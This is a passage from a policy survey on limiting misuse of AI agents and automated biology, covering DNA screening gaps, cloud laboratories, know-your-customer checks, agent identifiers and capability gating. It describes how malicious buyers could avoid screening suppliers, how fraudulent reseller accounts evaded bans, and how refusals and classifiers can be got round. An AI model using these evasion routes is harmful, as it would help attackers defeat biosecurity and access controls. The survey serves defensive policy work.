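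NSTM-6 works through federal funding, so it does not restrict where the amateur biologist, who has no federal grant, buys his DNA. Nor does it cover private companies, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Officials are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it provides no means of making that happen. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Those with many federally funded buyers may well do so, because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to start.

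Partial screening coverage gives less protection than it appears to when buyers can choose their supplier. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a malicious buyer who picked a supplier at random would have about a 72% chance of facing an effective check, but one who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid checks entirely. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with certification, because federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers are approved, and anyone who knows that can work out which are not.

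## Cloud laboratories: controlling remote use of a shared facility

DNA screening covers only the purchase of the gene. The amateur biologist still has bench work to do after that, and the robots in a cloud laboratory could do much of it for him.

A customer opens an account, gives an affiliation and payment details, and sets out the experiment in the operator's software, which translates each step into instructions for machines. The customer sends samples or uses the operator's materials, and robots move these between instruments that dispense, heat and measure. According to Brockmann and colleagues, many labs show the data in near-real time and let the customer adjust the experiment while it runs. The customer then downloads the results, and some operators also ship physical products back.

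Contract research organisations also sell laboratory work, but their own staff do most of it. The customer asks for a result, such as the toxicity of a compound, and the staff decide how to get it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019) points out that these staff have to know what experiment the customer wants, while a cloud lab's operator doesn't necessarily know what its machines are doing. Cloud labs were also cheaper. Transcriptic, an early operator, charged about half as much as a conventional contract organisation.

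### Whether remote robots could replace bench skill

AI helped novices in the trials much more with tasks on a computer than with tasks at the bench. A cloud lab could narrow that gap, because an agent can write the experiment and robots can carry it out. Brockmann and colleagues think cloud labs would appeal to a small group that wants to hide its work, since the group would need fewer qualified people and no laboratory of its own.

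They expect the help to be limited to development and testing, however, because producing a weapon on a military scale in someone else's laboratory would almost certainly attract attention. Customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment and foresee where it may fail, and robots can't yet perform some techniques. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that troubleshooting is often the slowest part of biology. Agents may since have made troubleshooting easier, although they, like remote customers, can't inspect a sample in person.

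For a long time, few people could use a cloud lab. A 2025 RAND survey counted 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide, but most seem to have run their labs for internal use. In early 2026 only a handful served outside customers, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Ginkgo Bioworks and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic). Emerald's contracts reportedly started above $250,000 a year. Each operator had its own specialised software, and its staff worked with customers to adapt every project to the machines. A contract research organisation was usually easier to use for a one-off experiment.

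### What GPT-5 did at Ginkgo and what people did

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the best-known test of an AI model in a cloud lab. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in an extract of broken-open cells instead of in living ones. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, explains how GPT-5 searched for cheaper recipes.

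GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, most of them holding a trial recipe. A program checked each design against rules on layout, volumes and available ingredients. Ginkgo's robots ran the approved plates, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, it tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The best recipe produced the test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

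Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the robots followed, so GPT-5 could change only what went into the wells. Staff also prepared and loaded the materials, reformulated ingredients that the machines dispensed badly, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got access to the internet, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. But staff had also just improved the cell extract and the DNA, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

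The work is good evidence that an agent can direct thousands of similar experiments, but much weaker evidence that one could take an unskilled customer from an idea to a result, because experts had built and maintained everything around the agent. Several models have also been released since GPT-5, and newer systems may give agents more to do. Ginkgo is building an automated laboratory for the drug company Novo that can connect to agents that can write protocols, as Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*.

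### Cheaper access since March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its laboratory to customers through a web browser. They can describe an experiment in ordinary language to an AI agent called EstiMate, which checks whether the machines can run it and quotes a price. Lab Critics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that only three standard protocols were on sale at launch, two for making proteins and one for drawing pictures with bacteria. Ginkgo accepted no samples from customers and sent them only data.

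The menu has since grown to 14 protocols, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists prices from $25 for a bacterial picture to $1,399 for setting up one type of measurement. According to the same reference, an agent can place an order by submitting an email address and the experiment's inputs, and then receives a link to a payment page. Some services now list purified protein among their deliverables, so the company may have started shipping materials.

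The reference doesn't mention identity checks or screening, but it is a technical manual, and Ginkgo may do both once an order arrives. IEEE Spectrum's *Synthetic Biology Behemoth Aims to Police Its Own Industry* describes the company's work on detecting dangerous DNA. Agent Skills' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a set of third-party instructions for agents, warns that users may need an account or institutional access, so it is unclear what a new customer has to prove.

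One $39 service tests whether a cell-free system can make a protein from the customer's sequence. The amateur biologist could easily afford that. Open Enzyme's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* (2026) reports that in May an outside project received an offer at this price after giving EstiMate a link to its web pages, though the project had not made a formal request.

Single experiments were already cheap in 2019, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put Emerald's average at $25. The cost of becoming a customer has changed more. Someone with $10,000 could not have paid for even a month of a $250,000 annual contract, but could now buy 256 of the $39 tests. Those tests answer only one narrow question, so the comparison is better evidence of who can become a customer than of what they can do with the lab.

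### Checking customers, materials and whole experiments

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) contains a fairly full set of controls. Customers must describe their samples truthfully and may use only materials suitable for Biosafety Level 2 or below. Emerald must certify any potentially hazardous substance new to its system before accepting it. The company can inspect samples and experiments, refuse any experiment for any reason, and ban customers permanently. The agreement mostly allows Emerald to use these controls without requiring it to, so the company can read every protocol but has not promised to do so.

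Emerald Cloud Lab also restricts use to humans, while Ginkgo publishes instructions for agents. Emerald's rule puts a person's name on each order, but it would be hard to enforce against a customer who has an agent write the experiment and then submits it personally.

Customer vetting has been uneven. Transcriptic asked for a name, an email address and some details of the customer's organisation, and would not ship to or from homes. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that operators can always verify a customer's affiliation. They expect such checks to hinder individuals more than states, because a state could hide a covert programme behind a real university.

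Cloud labs can apply sequence screening to the DNA they use, but they also need to screen the protocol, the full list of steps, as a whole rather than checking each step or ingredient separately. Two permitted chemicals may give off a toxic gas when mixed, and mixing, warming and measuring look much the same in harmless and harmful work. Changing a microbe can also be legitimate or malicious, and the operator can't tell which without knowing what the whole experiment is meant to achieve.

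A mistake in the Ginkgo trial shows the limits of checking only whether a protocol can run. GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and designed a plate whose wells received only two of the listed ingredients, both sugars. The plate could not have produced any protein, but the design passed the automated check and the robots ran it. A reviewer who asked what the plate was for would have noticed the mistake. A malicious experiment would be harder to catch because its design would make scientific sense.

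*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper about automated laboratories, describes a similar problem with accidents, where AI-written instructions can be valid code and still be physically dangerous. It proposes simulating each plan and testing it against safety limits before any robot moves. An operator could also check for misuse at that point, though a ban on certain purposes is much harder to write into software than a maximum temperature.

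The reviewer also needs to see earlier orders. In the Ginkgo trial each round built on the last, so a reviewer who saw only one plate would have learned little about where the work was heading. Human review is practical only for whole plates rather than individual recipes. At half an hour each, reviewing 480 plates would take 240 hours, or about nine hours a week for six months. Reviewing all 29,527 recipes separately would take almost 15,000 hours.

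An automated laboratory records every action along with the data, which makes this kind of review possible. Brockmann and colleagues note that investigators could use these records as evidence. However, the records may not prove intent to break the law, which prosecutors in many countries have to show in export cases.

### What the law requires and what operators choose

The clearest legal duties concern exports. The Australia Group, whose 43 participants include all the EU countries, keeps common lists of organisms, chemicals and equipment whose export its members control. A customer may need a licence to send a listed pathogen to a cloud lab abroad, and the operator may need one to send a listed pathogen back. Data is harder to regulate. According to Brockmann and colleagues, countries disagree about whether giving a foreign customer access to software counts as an export, and many results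 could fall under an exemption for basic research. Ginkgo's original policy was to return only data, which kept dangerous materials from customers but meant that customs officers had nothing to inspect.

Ordinary laws on dangerous materials also apply in cloud labs. Emerald's customers must supply the documents that Texas and federal rules require for restricted substances. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) describes federal agencies' broader biosafety guidelines for American biomedical laboratories. No US law appears to specifically require a cloud lab to vet its customers or read their protocols, so each operator decides what checks to make. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* criticizes the division of responsibility for biosecurity among dozens of agencies, and gives cloud labs as an example of a new challenge that the government tends to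 handle haphazardly.

A pending bill would create at least five new cloud labs within four years, which researchers could use from anywhere in the country (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)*, 2026). Officials would first have to plan for access and cybersecurity. The commission's summary of the bill doesn't mention screening customers or experiments. That seems a missed opportunity, since a publicly funded network could set the standard for private ones.

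RAND has proposed an industry consortium to develop common security practices, much as DNA suppliers did through the IGSC. In 2019, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggested a minimum for self-regulation: customer screening, controlled access to substances, screening of experiments in context, and secure networks. A consortium should be easier to organise among a handful of operators than among hundreds of DNA suppliers, and a customer refused by one member would have few alternatives. But the consortium would be voluntary, and it would not automatically cover companies that buy an automated laboratory for their own use, as Novo is doing. Contract research organisations would need similar rules, because refused customers could otherwise turn to them.

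### Price and conversation as accidental controls

Before Ginkgo's launch, high prices and contact with staff screened out many unsuitable customers, although neither was there for security. A contract cost more than $250,000, which excluded amateur biologists and almost all malicious beginners. Customers who could pay still had to discuss their projects with the staff who adapted those projects to the machines, and the staff could ask difficult questions.

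A high price is a poor safeguard because it excludes honest people with little money but not a state with plenty. Conversation with staff is better, since a customer with a false story has to keep it consistent in front of experts. Both safeguards are fragile because operators have good commercial reasons to remove them. An operator can lower its price to attract more customers and improve its software so that they need less help, without anyone deciding to relax security. EstiMate, for example, now makes an initial assessment that would otherwise require a conversation with staff.

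Some of the price barrier may last. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect physical testing to remain expensive without major investment in laboratories, even as AI makes new hypotheses almost free. Such investment has begun. According to an April letter from Ginkgo Bioworks, a US national laboratory plans to have 97 of the company's robotic carts by 2030.

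For now, the short menu probably limits misuse of Ginkgo's service more than its prices do. Ginkgo keeps the menu short for a commercial reason too. Jason Kelly, its chief executive, told Lab Critics that customers of earlier cloud labs had often blamed the operator when their own untested designs failed. The company hopes eventually to offer any experiment that a scientist could do at a bench, and the menu would then no longer prevent much misuse.

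An operator could keep the benefits of cheap access by selling standard, low-risk tests automatically and having staff review anything unusual. Ginkgo already asks customers to get in touch about some sequences longer than 1,800 DNA units, though its reference doesn't give a security reason. The operator would have to make the review a deliberate policy with its own budget, so that it continues as the software improves. Providers of AI agents already sell $20 subscriptions without asking what the agent is for, so a provider that wants to know has to build the question into its service.

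## Know-your-customer rules for AI agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules can involve several different checks on an AI agent's users, and a company that makes only one of them can truthfully say that it verifies its customers.

### Four things that KYC can establish

| What the provider establishes | Usual evidence | What a dishonest customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is a real person | A live selfie or a similar test | Use a false name |
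| Who the customer is | A government ID that matches the selfie | Lie about why they want the service |
| What they want the service for | A description of the work, perhaps confirmed by an employer | Change plans after getting access |
| Whether their use still fits that purpose | Repeated checks, and comparison of their activity with what they declared | Misuse the service too slowly or subtly for anyone to notice |

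The extortionist from the first section is a real person and may well have a valid passport, so the first two checks would not exclude them. The third would at least force them to invent a job and describe it consistently. The fourth overlaps with monitoring, which a later section covers.

A provider can also establish that someone is real without learning who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that a trusted issuer verify once that someone is a real person and give them a digital credential that proves only that. This would make it harder for one person to open a thousand accounts, but it wouldn't hinder anyone who needs only one.

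### The banking model and its results

Banks make most of these checks on an ordinary business customer. When a small import firm opens an account, for example, the bank confirms that the firm exists, identifies the people who ultimately own it, compares their names with sanctions lists and asks what payments to expect. If the firm seems risky, the bank asks for more evidence. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. If a firm that expected $20,000 a month receives $2 million from companies it never mentioned, software raises an alert and an employee investigates. If the payments still look suspicious, the bank reports them to the authorities.

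*Know Your Scientist* calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks "a proven model" and recommends them for biological AI tools. Its evidence is that modern payment systems handle enormous volumes despite the checks. This shows that customers can tolerate KYC, but it doesn't show that KYC stops much crime.

Anti-money-laundering controls appear to intercept little criminal money. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that they intercept less than 0.1% of it and that compliance costs more than 100 times what authorities recover. Other estimates are somewhat higher. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system, and Europol found in 2016 that European Union countries finally confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds.

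Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but if the true total were only a third of the one Pol used, the share intercepted would still be below 0.3%. A more serious problem with his figure is that seizures are a poor measure of what KYC achieves. The checks may deter some people from laundering money, make it more expensive for others and leave records that help the police solve crimes. The seizure figures include none of these benefits, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how large they are.

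Pol's estimate is therefore a reason to expect identity checks to do little against organised criminals, who can pay specialists to get around them. It is much weaker evidence about how the checks would affect a teenager with a grudge, who has no such help and may give up when a website requires a passport.

KYC can also exclude honest customers. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups, such as charities working in war zones and small money-transfer firms, because checking them cost more than their business was worth. AI companies could have a similar reason to turn away independent security researchers, who bring in little revenue and make alarming requests.

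### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now run under the name Daybreak, is the most developed know-your-customer scheme for AI agents. It gives vetted security workers abilities that OpenAI blocks for everyone else. When OpenAI launched the pilot, it argued that other developers would soon offer many models with strong cyber abilities, some of them open-weight, and that defenders should get such abilities first.

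| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 February | The pilot opens, with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models |
| 14 April | OpenAI begins expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adds tiers |
| 1 June | Individuals who use the most permissive models must have a login that resists phishing |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
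| 1 September | OpenAI starts to require a hardware security key for every individual account |
| 1 October | Existing individual members who have not met the security requirements lose access |

Under Blue, some general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, and Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains the checks. The company did not want to decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves, so it preferred objective criteria, such as "strong KYC and identity verification", which it could automate over time.

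Suppose the security engineer applies on her own. According to OpenAI, she must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. She sets up at least two secure ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical security key, and saves recovery keys in case she loses them. Her password and text-message codes stop working. She can start the identity check only after these steps. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check covers her government ID and other signals, such as the health of her device, and that OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to carry it out.

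Passing does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the applicant's intended use and her ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Banks do not ask whether a customer will benefit the public. Asking this makes sense when a company is rationing something dangerous, but the answer is hard to judge objectively, and the test probably favours people who already have a reputation.

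The identity check links a real person to the account once. The security key then protects the account at each login, because it holds a secret that a thief cannot easily copy or trick the user into revealing. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing.

If her employer applies instead, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it, according to OpenAI. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise, its planned defensive work and the workspace it will use. Governments have a separate application. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, a customer that breaks the programme's rules must cover third parties' claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives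 the employer a strong reason to control which staff use the access.

Only organisations can now apply for Red, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. OpenAI says it may vet an enterprise as a whole instead of checking each person's identity. It may therefore know less about each user of its most permissive models than it does about Blue users, and rely on the employer to know the rest. That is reasonable for a large bank with a security department but riskier for a firm of three people.

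OpenAI warns in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company has announced how many defenders it has approved but not how many malicious applicants it has refused, so outsiders can't tell how well the vetting works.

OpenAI found an error in its own verification process and removed access from the individual Blue members it affected. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had lost access without warning after more than a month, and that a second check then found them ineligible. OpenAI apologised and invited the affected members to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

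### Which ordinary users have to show identification

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some ordinary customers for identity documents, but neither asks everyone.

OpenAI started with developers, announcing identity checks in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models in their own software. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said in explanation that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, according to Biometric Update. The current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limit each person to one account or organisation and don't mention a 90-day period.

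Checks on consumers came later. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report from June 2026, says that in January OpenAI started using a model to estimate whether ChatGPT users were under 18. An adult misclassified as a minor can lift the resulting restrictions with a selfie, an ID or both. The report also describes a new request for an ID and a live video on 17 June, but the evidence is one user's screenshot. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI tells customers that it occasionally asks for a government ID and makes no exceptions.

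Anthropic emailed users on 10 June 2026 about a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, that allows the company to request a passport or driving licence and a selfie. A spokesperson said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes a broader policy, under which a request may also appear when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine checks.

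A person can therefore still get a capable agent without showing a passport if nothing about the account triggers a check. The provider usually has the customer's payment details, which are some evidence of identity but were never meant to prove it.

### Checks by companies that rent out computing power

Cloud companies could check customers instead of AI providers doing so. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, explains the most detailed proposal. Cloud companies would keep records on customers who develop AI, assign each a risk profile and tell the US government about suspicious activity, such as a developer using far more computing power than its stated project needs. The government could then order the cloud company to stop serving that customer. The scheme would cover only the largest training projects, using a threshold that officials could adjust.

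The US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies in January 2024. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the draft would have required these companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to try to identify the real owners behind each account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, including customers of resellers.

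Cloud computing is a better chokepoint than DNA synthesis because a few companies dominate it. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. But much of what the government wanted to know, such as how a customer tests its model for safety, could come only from the customer. A group of French experts also warned that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets.

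The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) that since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Operators of such data centres therefore need to know which of their customers are Chinese companies.

These measures mainly concern who develops powerful models, whereas the people who misuse agents usually did not develop them. A cloud company that rents servers to OpenAI knows that OpenAI is its customer but does not learn which of OpenAI's subscribers is an extortionist. Checks on cloud customers would be more useful against someone who rents a server to run a downloaded model, because that person has no account with an AI provider to check. However, the 2024 draft required full verification only for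 foreign customers, and the government would have learned of them mostly when they trained a model, not when they used one.

### Research institutions that vouch for their members

*Know Your Scientist* would leave much of the checking to universities, hospitals, government laboratories and companies that do biological research. These institutions already vet their staff, and the organisation that hosts the AI tool would add two further tiers of checks.

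In the first tier, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and intended use. The host decides which institutions to trust and can be stricter for more dangerous tools. It might accept most universities for a small protein model, but require a biosafety committee and a good compliance record for a model that can design whole genomes. The host also refuses anyone on a government exclusion list and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

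The second tier screens what the tool produces, and the user's declared purpose helps reviewers interpret ambiguous results. If a researcher who said she was developing an influenza vaccine generates something resembling a viral protein, software flags it and a reviewer lets her continue. If someone who said he was studying mitochondria generates the same thing, the reviewer investigates further.

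The third tier covers patterns over months, such as repeated flags or work that gradually departs from the declared project. A person has to review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tool can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of users they had banned, so that those users could not move to a competitor. The proposal compares this division of labour to the US programme for dangerous pathogens, in which the government decides who is legally barred and each registered laboratory controls access to its own facilities.

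Institutional vouching relies on people who know the applicant and can notice things that a passport scan can't reveal. The proposal describes the extra work as marginal, but it could be considerable. Smaller colleges may already struggle to supervise DNA orders under the new American policy. A university also has an incentive not to report a suspicious researcher if doing so could end access for all its other researchers. Hosts would therefore have to treat an institution that reports a problem promptly better than one that conceals it.

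The proposal is limited to biological tools, partly because general-purpose models have so many legitimate users. A vouching scheme for an agent like Dots would leave out most of its subscribers, because no institution is responsible for what they do with it at home.

### Stolen, borrowed and fraudulent accounts

An identity check doesn't show who uses an account later. A security key makes it much harder for a stranger to steal an engineer's account, but it doesn't stop her from handing over the key or running a task for a friend. OpenAI prohibits its members from sharing or selling their access. Because the account is in her name, she would have to explain anything her friend did with it, which gives her a better reason to refuse than the contract alone.

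Large groups of false accounts are a different problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, nearly 700 per account. The episode is good evidence of how easily a determined customer could get accounts, although copying a competitor's product is not misuse in the sense of this survey and Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling it an attack.

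The companies went through services that resell access to AI models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The most common ways in were accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. Those accounts are meant to help people with little money or no large employer, so the fraud made access harder for those people.

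Anthropic identified the companies from their behaviour and technical records, not from what they declared at sign-up. Accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic says it traced accounts to individual researchers.

A strict identity check would have made this much more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a usable false identity costs $50 and can open only one account. A service with 20,000 accounts would have to spend $1 million, plus $50 to replace each account that was banned. A criminal who needs one account would spend $50. KYC is therefore a good defence against schemes that need thousands of accounts but a weak one against a single determined criminal, who may do more harm.

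### Resellers and agents that act for someone else

Resale weakens KYC even when nobody commits fraud. A provider that sells through another company may know that company well but know nothing about its customers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its more permissive models through third-party platforms, where it has less information about the user and the purpose. It has since authorised access through security companies that build its models into their own products, as described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The obvious remedy is to require resellers to carry out the same checks and keep the records, as the American draft rule for cloud companies would have done, though the provider still has to verify that they do so.

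Agents create a similar gap for every business they deal with. Suppose the amateur biologist's agent orders a test from a cloud laboratory. The laboratory may receive an email address, a description of the experiment and a payment, without learning whether a person read the order or who the agent's principal is (the person or organisation it acts for). The agent's supplier may have verified the biologist's identity, but the laboratory has no way to know that.

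Researchers have proposed closing this gap with identifiers for agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, suggests giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, along with information that would help others decide how to deal with it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, would adapt the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A user could give an agent limited permissions, and anyone the agent approached could check who had granted them.

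In the biologist's case, the laboratory might receive a signed message confirming that a verified customer had authorised this agent to spend up to $39 on one test, so it would not need his passport. If the order raised concerns, the laboratory could ask the agent's provider to contact him, or the police could obtain his name through the courts. This would spread less personal information than having every shop and laboratory check customers' identities itself.

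An identifier works only if sellers require it, because someone running a downloaded agent can leave it out. A shop that refuses all unidentified agents will lose some honest customers. Laboratories and DNA suppliers are sensible places to start, because they have more reason than a bookshop to refuse anonymous orders. Agents also hire other agents, so every agent in the chain would have to pass the identifier on. If one didn't, the laboratory would have only an email address to identify the customer.

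### State-backed users with valid papers

A government can pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks with genuine documents, because it can issue a real passport to its own operative, found a real company and employ real scientists there. *Know Your Scientist* concedes that well-resourced states can set up front institutions and that its scheme is mainly a defence against people acting alone. It suggests that the methods banks use to trace hidden owners might uncover some fronts, though the results of KYC in banking are a reason for caution.

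A hostile state may not need a front. The North Korean operatives in Anthropic's 2025 report got jobs at technology companies, and someone in that position could ask an unsuspecting employer to vouch for them. Insiders who turn malicious after years of honest work are even harder to catch, because everything they declared was true at the time. In these cases, the useful part of KYC is the last step, comparing what people do with what they said they would do.

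### Privacy and free expression

Identity checks require customers to hand over documents that criminals want to steal. Anthropic says that its supplier, Persona, holds customers' IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems or train its own models on them. OpenAI also uses Persona, so one supplier may hold documents for customers of both companies. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about vendors accumulating sensitive identity data.

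Storing identity documents exposes users to data breaches. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach at one of its suppliers might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which they had submitted mostly to appeal decisions about their age. Users can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Deleting the images soon after a check would limit the damage from a breach, but a provider might need them as evidence if it later suspected fraud.

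People may also ask fewer questions when an account carries their legal name. A woman planning to leave a violent husband, or an employee wondering whether to report his company, has good reason to worry about who could see the record. BlueDot Impact raises a similar concern about people who use AI as a therapist. It also points out that therapy doesn't require dangerous capabilities, so a provider could limit identity checks to the few capabilities that are dangerous. That would address much of the concern. Subscribers also lose less anonymity than people who use a free service, because they have usually paid with a card in their own name.

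That answer depends on providers keeping the checks narrow. Anthropic already lists "routine platform integrity checks" as a possible reason for a request, and customers cannot predict what will prompt one.

### People whom the checks leave out

The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, though fewer are potential customers because many are children or have no internet connection. The document rules also exclude some people who have identification. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper licences, and both require a working camera. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Accepting more kinds of document would help fraudsters as well as honest applicants, so a provider might do better to let a known organisation confirm an applicant's identity in person.

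Independent security researchers do some of the most useful defensive work, but they have a harder time getting access. They can't apply for Daybreak Red, and a failed identity check can keep them out of Blue. Defenders have also met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In the support forum post *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi describes himself as a certified bug hunter who works only on systems he has permission to test, and says that OpenAI's check repeatedly failed and restarted. Forum complaints like this one can't show how common such failures are.

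OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed explanation would also help fraudsters try again. But OpenAI chose objective criteria to avoid arbitrary decisions, and a refusal with no reason or appeal is arbitrary to the applicant. A human reviewer could read a researcher's published work and ask a few questions about it without revealing how the automated check works. With thousands of members rather than millions, OpenAI could probably afford such reviews.

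Amateur biologists would fare worst under institutional vouching. *Know Your Scientist* argues there is little reason for people without an affiliation to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents. That is hard to dispute for the most dangerous tools, but applying the same rule to ordinary ones would shut out people like the survey respondents who had doctorates but worked in community laboratories or at home.

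The proposal allows an institution to sponsor an outsider if it vets the person and takes responsibility for supervising them. A university would risk a great deal by sponsoring a stranger who works in a garage, and it would gain little. A community laboratory such as Genspace would be more willing, since its directors already assess members and their projects. But hosts would first have to accept such laboratories as trustworthy institutions, and one member's misconduct could cause all the others to lose access.

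## Capability gating: giving different users different abilities

Knowing who a customer is matters only if the provider can give that customer a different agent from the one everyone else gets. Providers can do this in five main ways. The shallowest changes how a model answers certain requests, and the deepest confines an ability to its own part of the model, which the provider can switch off.

### From refusals to separate models

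Developers train models to decline some requests. Google says it designed Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to refuse prompts for malicious code or instructions involving dangerous biological materials (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). Refusals suit rules that apply to everybody, because the model usually can't distinguish the customers the provider trusts from others, so a security engineer and an extortionist would get the same answer. The ability also stays in the model, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use it in full.

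Safeguard classifiers are better suited to gating. Since a classifier is separate from the model, a provider can apply it strictly to one account and loosely to another. One model can then serve several groups of customers, and the provider can move someone to another tier just by changing settings. But the model behind the classifier keeps its full abilities, and classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for security professionals, warns that classifiers may block even work that the company has approved.

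A provider can also limit how customers use an ability. Anthropic lets approved security firms build defensive products on its models, but only if the firms' customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. An extortionist who bought such a product would get only the functions the firm had built into it. Another limit is a cap on the number of tasks, which would barely affect an engineer who tests one network but would hamper a criminal who wants to attack thousands of small firms. The cap wouldn't stop a single careful attack on one hospital.

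Google keeps some abilities in a separate model. Anyone can use Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only members of Google's Fairwind Program can use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Someone who gets around the ordinary model's safeguards still doesn't have access to the specialised one. But the ordinary model keeps whatever it learned about hacking from its general training, which may be a lot if it programs well.

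A developer who wants to be confident that a model lacks an ability can leave the relevant text out of its training data, which is called data filtering. But each combination of abilities needs its own training run, and few companies could afford to train a frontier model several times.

### Isolating an ability during training

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run.

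Each layer of a language model contains a large block of parameters that does much of the processing. GRAM keeps that block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. The developer labels the training text by subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both process the text, while the other modules stay off. Training always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, about half in the main experiment, so knowledge specific to virology builds up mostly in the module. On general text, training always updates the core, and the developer occasionally switches on a random module too, so that the core works with or without one.

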